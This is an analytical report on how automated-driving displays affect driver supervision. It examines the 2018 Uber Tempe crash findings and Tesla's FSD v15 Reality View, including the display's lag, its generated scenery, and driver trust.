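The gap between the last two rows comes from a delay that Uber built into the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

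After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds, so the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of practical use. The preliminary report had said that emergency braking was switched off and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects both points.

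An immediate alert would probably not have been enough either. It would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas the median driver in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator needed about two seconds to start steering after a takeover request. Immediate braking could have made the crash less severe. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian at that point, and constant braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

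### When a better display could have helped

The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit the pedestrian. She had just entered the left lane, within the area an attentive driver would normally scan. The NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

That deadline is probably too strict. It seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from the time remaining, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at a steady speed. At 0.92 g, the braking that police considered possible on that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, which it covers in 1.1 seconds without braking. A driver therefore had nearly three seconds after the bend to get the brakes fully on, minus a few tenths of a second for the pressure to build up.

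During most of that time, the display would have lacked both of the clues that the silent-failure experiments tested. It would have shown a box around the pedestrian and a planned path passing to her right. But the system wrongly predicted that she would move along the left lane, when she was walking across it. From an arrow showing that prediction, the driver could have seen that the car was not going to brake for her. Leaving out predictions to reduce clutter, as the Ulm results suggest for busy streets, would have removed the most useful clue here.

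Even the arrow would have been of limited use. A driver who had noticed the pedestrian would have seen the danger without a display. The arrow could only have stopped the driver from waiting to see whether the car would react, and braking at once would have been safer than studying the display.

A display that showed the car's planned speed could have misled the driver. The car was due to turn right at the next intersection, and 3.6 seconds before impact the software produced a plan to slow down for the turn. The driver could have mistaken this planned slowdown for a response to the pedestrian.

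Smoothing the picture could have misled the driver more. If a separate process had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, the screen might have shown a steady figure crossing the road. A driver could reasonably have concluded that the car could predict where she was going, although the driving software had discarded those positions.

None of these displays would have worked for a person who was looking down, but a sound would have had a better chance. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver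 did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three.

### The tablet or the phone

After the crash, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface. According to the NTSB, she also said she had not used either of her phones until she called emergency services. If her account had been true, the crash would have been strong evidence that the diagnostic screen took her eyes off the road just before impact.

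The final report contradicts her. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Video from inside the car shows her putting her phone at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, before she set off. She looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and about six seconds before impact she looked down again for five seconds. She therefore missed nearly all the time between the first detection and the emergency.

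The tablet's data fit this account. Its last recorded use was 19 minutes before the crash, when the system signaled that it was disengaging. The operator took over three seconds later, tagged the event and soon switched the automation back on. For the rest of the trip, the tablet showed nothing that needed her input, and she did not touch it. According to the preliminary report, there were also no faults or diagnostic messages at the time of the crash.

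The direction of the operator's gaze and the streaming records together make it much more likely that she was looking at her phone than at the tablet. This evidence is indirect. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the video doesn't show her watching the programme, and the lack of taps on the tablet doesn't prove she wasn't looking at it, since she could have read it without touching it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted by her phone. The crash therefore does not show that the diagnostic screen caused her inattention.

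The NTSB found that people could see much more at the site than the car's cameras recorded, so poor visibility is not a good explanation either. The pedestrian appears in the car's videos only about two seconds before impact, but in a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet (194 metres).

### One person for the road and the screen

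The NTSB found that the tablet had made the monitoring task simpler, but that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do. She now occasionally had to look away from the road to enter a tag. This is a sound objection to using a single operator, but the crash doesn't show how much harm that arrangement did, because she had nothing to tag at the time.

The crash provides better evidence about the loss of a second observer. Uber's software left the most severe emergencies to the operator, and Volvo's safety systems were off. Without a second operator, nobody else in the car could notice the pedestrian or tell the driver to stop watching television. The NTSB regards the second person as a safeguard against missed hazards and a reminder to the driver of their duties. A second operator absorbed in tagging events on a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but would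 have been more likely to notice that the driver was looking at her phone for a third of the drive.

The NTSB considers prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. Giving her fewer diagnostic duties would not have removed this problem and might have worsened it by leaving her with less to do.

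A camera recorded Uber's operators, so the company could have discovered the habit. But supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

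### Recommendations and changes

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them about what a screen should show. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require safety reports from companies that test automated cars on public roads, and to assess whether the companies' safeguards include adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require applications that include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the applications before granting permits. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish introducing a formal safety management system.

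Uber had separated the two jobs again by the time it resumed public testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The person in the driver's seat watched the road and took over if necessary, while a second person handled the tablet and helped keep watch. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

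Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's type changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked without the one-second delay even if braking could only soften a collision. Volvo's warning and automatic braking stayed on. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash with a newer version of the software and reported that the car would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it already knew about, the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle a different mistake.

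## Tesla's driving display and whether it shows what the system uses

Tesla shows far more on the centre screen of the cars it sells than Uber did on the tablet in its test car, which displayed little more than a route. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, changes lanes, turns and parks. For years, the screen showed drawings of the objects that the software had recognised. Since 21 November 2026, some drivers have instead seen a realistic moving picture of the street, generated by a separate neural network. The picture includes marks for the car's next moves, but the driving software may not have taken into account a pedestrian who appears in it.

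### From drawn objects to messages about the plan

The older display worked like those of most carmakers. According to *四大工程秘密* ("Four engineering secrets"), an analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, the driving software produced lane lines and a list of objects with their categories and positions. A graphics program, in Tesla's case the game engine Godot, then placed ready-made 3D models at those positions. Dagens PS (2026) describes the result as simplified models, coloured lines and symbols for vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles.

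Such a screen shows a pedestrian only if the software has reported one, so a driver who sees a person on the road but not on the screen can tell that the software has made a mistake. Overlays exposed a missed hazard in the same way in the experiments.

In 2023, Tesla added more about the car's intentions. Inferse reproduces the release notes, from a time when the software was still called FSD Beta:

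| Addition | What it told the driver |
|---|---|
| Text above the picture | What the car planned to do or was waiting for, such as "Waiting for bicyclist" |
| A wider path | The space the car would take up, and so which objects might be in its way |
| Moving blue chevrons on the path | Where the car would slow down, with their opacity and speed showing how sharply |
| A black or white line across the path | Where the car planned to stop |
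| Traffic lights in blue | Which lights the software considered relevant to its route |

The chevrons and the stop line add information about speed that a plain path line lacks. If someone is crossing and the path has neither mark, the driver can conclude that the car isn't planning to brake. The blue traffic lights and the message about the bicyclist also go beyond recognition by connecting an object to what the car is doing.

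From version 12, according to 钛媒体, Tesla moved its driving software to an end-to-end system, in which a neural network learns to turn camera images into driving commands, and gradually removed intermediate results such as lists of objects. If the network that steers doesn't use such a list, a car drawn on the screen shows that some part of the software recognised a car, but not that the steering depends on that recognition.

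### How Reality View makes its picture

Tesla introduced Reality View with FSD version 15, which it first sent to members of its Early Access Program. Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat* reports that the first release went mainly to newer Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, and that the software requires Tesla's AI4 computer. Tesla plans a wider release in December.

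Tesla's release notes, which Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) reprints, describe a continuous view from a virtual camera above the car. They promise that drivers can "see and control what FSD is planning to do". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the method in posts on X. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) and 钛媒体 give these steps:

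1. A network called the Universal Vision Encoder condenses the video from the car's cameras into numerical features, 18 times a second.
2. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters turns these features into driving actions, such as steering and braking.
3. A separate model with about 1 billion parameters receives the same features. It takes the last picture it made, adds random noise, and then removes the noise in a way that fits the new features.
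4. It produces eight images at a time, which the centre screen plays at 36 images per second.

The screen also shows the planned route, large arrows before turns and a mark at the planned parking spot. Drivers can show the view full screen, show it with the map or show only the map. When the car reverses, the virtual camera moves to the front.

Reusing the encoder's features saves computing power, because processing the video takes a lot of computing and the car has already done it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, says the new picture takes less computing than the old one. Musk says it uses half of one of the computer's accelerators, the parts that run neural networks.

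Small errors show that a network is generating the scene. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the tester at first mistook the view for drone footage, but the road signs revealed that it was generated. Motori Magazine reports that kerbs and lane lines sometimes seem to warp. A bent line on the screen may come from the model that makes the picture, so it doesn't mean that the driving model has misjudged the lane. On the older display, a misplaced lane line was more likely to be a mistake by the recognition software.

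### Two meanings of "world model"

Musk describes the picture generator as a much smaller version of Tesla's "world model", a network that generates realistic driving scenes. Tesla runs the large version in its data centres. According to 钛媒体, this version can generate video for all eight cameras in response to driving commands, so engineers can replay a rare dangerous situation from another angle or test how the driving software would handle it.

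The term can also mean the environment model that a car bases its plans on. Reality View uses a model that runs separately from the driving model and sends its pictures to the screen, so it does not show the environment model.

Teslarati writes that the small version predicts what happens next, while 钛媒体 says it only draws the present scene from a new angle. The second account fits the steps above better, because each picture has to match the latest camera features. A realistic picture of where a pedestrian is now doesn't show where the car predicts she will be in two seconds, as a display of predictions would have to.

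Some press coverage blurs the distinction by assuming that the display shows how the driving model interprets the scene. BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* says the view can help readers understand how the car perceives the world. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* presents the main aim as giving drivers confidence that the car is seeing the world correctly.

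unwire.hk's *何小鵬談 Tesla FSD 實時行車畫面 稱技術不難要看算力花得值不值* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng, who heads the Chinese carmaker XPeng, thinks such pictures matter most for development and testing, and that the question is whether they are worth the computing power. He is a competitor and had seen Reality View only in online videos, but the pictures could well help engineers. If a dog is clear in the camera recording and missing from the generated picture, the encoder may have lost it. Engineers can take their time over this comparison, which a driver would have to make while travelling at 50 km/h.

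### When the screen shows a pedestrian the car ignores

A driver can't tell from the new display whether the car is taking a particular thing into account. Auto.cz gives the examples of a reflection in a shop window and a pedestrian crossing, either of which may appear in the picture without the car using it. The release notes describe the change as "replacing explicit model signals with a single end-to-end visualization".

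钛媒体 takes the opposite view. It argues that the driving model has recognised any pothole or obstacle on the screen, because the picture and the driving start from the same features. That doesn't follow, because although the shared features make it likely that the information reached the driving model, the model may give it no weight.

How much the display reveals depends on where the mistake occurs. The last column below follows from the reported design, since no published test covers these cases:

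| What goes wrong with a pedestrian in the road | Older display | Reality View |
|---|---|---|
| The first stage of processing loses her | No figure | Probably no figure, or a blurred one |
| Her image survives, but the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian | No figure, or the wrong one | A realistic pedestrian |
| The software recognises her but expects her to stop | A figure | A realistic pedestrian |

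In the first case, the shared encoder helps, and a missing figure can still warn the driver. But the warning may come late, because each picture starts from the previous one and could keep showing the person for a moment. A generative model can also fill a gap with a plausible guess, such as empty asphalt where the features are vague.

In the second case, the new display omits a clue that the old one gave. In the Uber crash, a display of recognised objects would have shown the software's changing labels for the pedestrian. A picture generated from the raw sensor features might have shown a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. That picture would have been accurate, but it would have suggested that the software had interpreted the scene correctly.

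In the third case, both displays look reassuring, and only marks showing the car's plan can reveal the mistake. The 2023 display showed the plan with the chevrons and the stop line. TechRadar mentions pins, blue lines and chevron arrows in Reality View, but not a stop line or blue traffic lights.

The display may also show errors while the car is driving correctly. If a cyclist blurred or vanished on the screen while the driving model was responding to him correctly, a driver who trusted the screen might brake unnecessarily. The early reviews describe distorted textures, signs and kerbs, but not missing or invented road users. But they cover only the first days of use, and an occasional missing cyclist is much harder to notice than a wobbling sign.

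Tesla could offer the older display as well. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* says Tesla tested version 15 in its robotaxis for months with the old interface, so the new driving software doesn't seem to rule out a display of recognised objects. Keeping both displays would use more computing power, however.

### Whether the route marks are more faithful than the scenery

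The marks for the route and the parking place probably reflect what the system uses more faithfully than the street drawn around them. A camera image shows the pedestrian and the kerb but not the car's decision to take the second exit, so the display needs information from the navigation or the driving model to mark that exit reliably. The picture generator could guess a likely path from the shape of the road, but it would often be wrong at junctions.

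A short test supports this for parking. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea reports that the Tesla owner Sawyer Merritt could see which space the car had chosen. Tapping another space did nothing, but when he switched to manual driving, selected the space he wanted and turned FSD back on, the car parked there. One parking manoeuvre is not much evidence, but it suggests that the marked space is the car's real target.

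The marks also differ in how much information they give about the next few seconds. An arrow for a turn may come from the navigation route alone, in which case it would still be correct even if the car were about to hit someone on the way to the junction. A line for the planned path gives more information if it comes from the driving model's current plan. Tesla hasn't explained where the line comes from, and the phrase about replacing explicit signals doesn't make clear whether the plan is one of them.

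During the first weekend, the tester in Teslarati was making a left turn he takes every day when the car startled him by first veering slightly to the right. An arrow to the left would have been correct but would not have prepared him for the swerve, which only an accurate line on the road could have shown in advance.

Owners could check the path line by filming the screen and comparing the line with where the car goes two seconds later. Over a few hundred turns, this would show how often the line was right. They can't check the displayed scenery this way, because a car will usually drive past a pedestrian on the pavement in the same way whether or not it has detected her.

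### How far behind the road the picture is

Reality View lags behind the road by around one second according to TechRadar, and by a fraction of a second according to Teslarati. Neither describes measuring the delay. Musk acknowledges that it is "a bit high" and says that a planned change will cut it by roughly 35%.

The reported design accounts for some of the delay. Eight images at 36 per second last 0.22 seconds, the same time as four encoder cycles at 18 per second. If the model takes those four cycles to produce each block of images and uses only the features available at the start, the first image is 0.22 seconds old when it appears and the last is about 0.42 seconds old. The cameras and the screen add some more. This fits a delay of about half a second better than a full second, but it doesn't rule out the longer figure. Musk plans to feed in newer features while the model is working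 on a block, which should reduce the part of the delay that comes from the design.

During the delay, the car travels this far:

| Speed | 0.4 seconds | 0.65 seconds (one second cut by 35%) | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 m | 1.8 m | 2.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 5.6 m | 9.0 m | 13.9 m |
| 110 km/h | 12.2 m | 19.9 m | 30.6 m |

These distances apply to stationary objects. With a one-second lag at 50 km/h, a crossing that looks 20 metres away on the screen is about 6 metres away. If the car ahead is driving at the same steady speed, the gap on the screen is still correct. But if that car brakes at 6 m/s², it has already lost 22 km/h by the time the braking appears. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a second, so someone who appears to be standing at the kerb may already be in the road.

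A driver therefore can't use the picture to react to a sudden hazard, even if everything in it is accurate. The lag matters less for a turn that the car announces well in advance. But if the marks also lag, the driver gets less notice. A lane change that the software decides on two seconds before the car moves would appear on the screen only one second before the move.

The delay will also matter if drivers start giving commands through the picture. According to Motori Magazine, Musk said on 27 November that an update within one to two weeks would let drivers tap a point in Reality View to send the car there. His examples were parking and moving up in a drive-through queue. Both happen at low speed, but even at 10 km/h a car travels nearly three metres during a one-second lag, more than the width of a typical parking space. The car would have to identify the place the driver meant from a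 tap on an out-of-date picture.

### Earlier notice of a manoeuvre

The best argument for the display is that a supervisor needs to know what the car will do next. techAU considers predicting this the hardest part of supervising FSD and expects clear marks to make it easier. Auto.cz thinks showing the car's intentions matters more than the realistic scenery, because the driver can object to a manoeuvre sooner. At a roundabout, for example, a floating arrow shows which exit the car will take, so a driver who sees that it is the wrong exit can take over before the car turns off.

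This benefit comes from the arrows and pins, which Tesla could also put on the older display. Realistic scenery may make it easier to see which side street an arrow points to. Testing this would require showing drivers the same marks in both kinds of scene and measuring how early they notice a wrong turn.

UN Regulation 171 divides the manoeuvres of the Level 2 systems it covers into three kinds: those the driver starts, those the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those the system starts by itself. The system has to tell the driver about the last two kinds before they begin, but a symbol or a short message is enough. Like Regulation 157 for Level 3 cars, Regulation 171 doesn't require a picture of what the system has detected, so a car can comply without anything like Reality View.

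European drivers don't have the new display yet. Tesla calls its system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and Auto.cz reports that it runs an older version, 14.2.2.7, in eleven countries under a provisional Dutch approval. The Dutch vehicle authority has to approve every update.

Version 15 also changes the sound of the turn signal. The clicks begin at normal volume and then fade until they are barely noticeable. Drivers can still learn from the first clicks that the car is about to turn or change lanes, but those who miss them can no longer rely on hearing and have to look at the screen or the road to find out.

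### Attention on the centre screen and confidence in the car

Reality View is a head-down display, so a driver who looks at it for two seconds at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without watching the road. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, objects that the feature draws attention from the road to the screen, and treats it as one of Tesla's gimmicks. A detailed picture that moves like a video game could plausibly hold a driver's gaze longer than a few grey blocks, but a driver might also need less time to recognise a realistic street.

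The same update gives some American drivers more to look at on the screen and loosens the camera-based monitoring meant to limit long glances away from the road. According to the release notes, the monitoring is less strict in FSD's higher-speed profiles. techAU calls this an odd choice for a system that still needs a human ready to take over. In Europe, by contrast, the Dutch authority approved stricter monitoring in mid-November.

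Unearned trust is a more serious danger, because it could remain even if drivers learned to keep their glances short. Drivers may reasonably take a sharp, complete picture of the street as proof that the car has interpreted the street correctly. The simulator experiment on silent failures found that drivers who saw the planned path on the windshield trusted the car more even after it had failed. Reality View's added scenery looks right more often than the driving software is right, so it could raise trust further without giving drivers better grounds for it, though whether it does is unknown.

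Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed recordings of earlier Teslas on ordinary roads. Drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, was on than after they had switched it off. This is independent evidence that attention drops during Level 2 driving, but the study didn't compare different displays, so it doesn't show how the display affects attention.

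No independent study of drivers' gaze or takeovers with Reality View had appeared by late November 2026, a week after the first cars received it. The evidence so far consists of owners' impressions. One owner told Musk that the display was not tiring after more than 1,000 miles. Merritt reported that the car braked for someone running across a car park before he had seen the person. That reflects well on the driving software, but it doesn't show that the display helped him.

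Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and attributes the improvement to the new encoder, but it has published neither the starting figure nor the underlying data. Even if the claim is true, it concerns how often the car needs help, not how well drivers respond when it does. If failures become much rarer, drivers will have fewer chances to learn that the car may have ignored a pedestrian shown on the screen.
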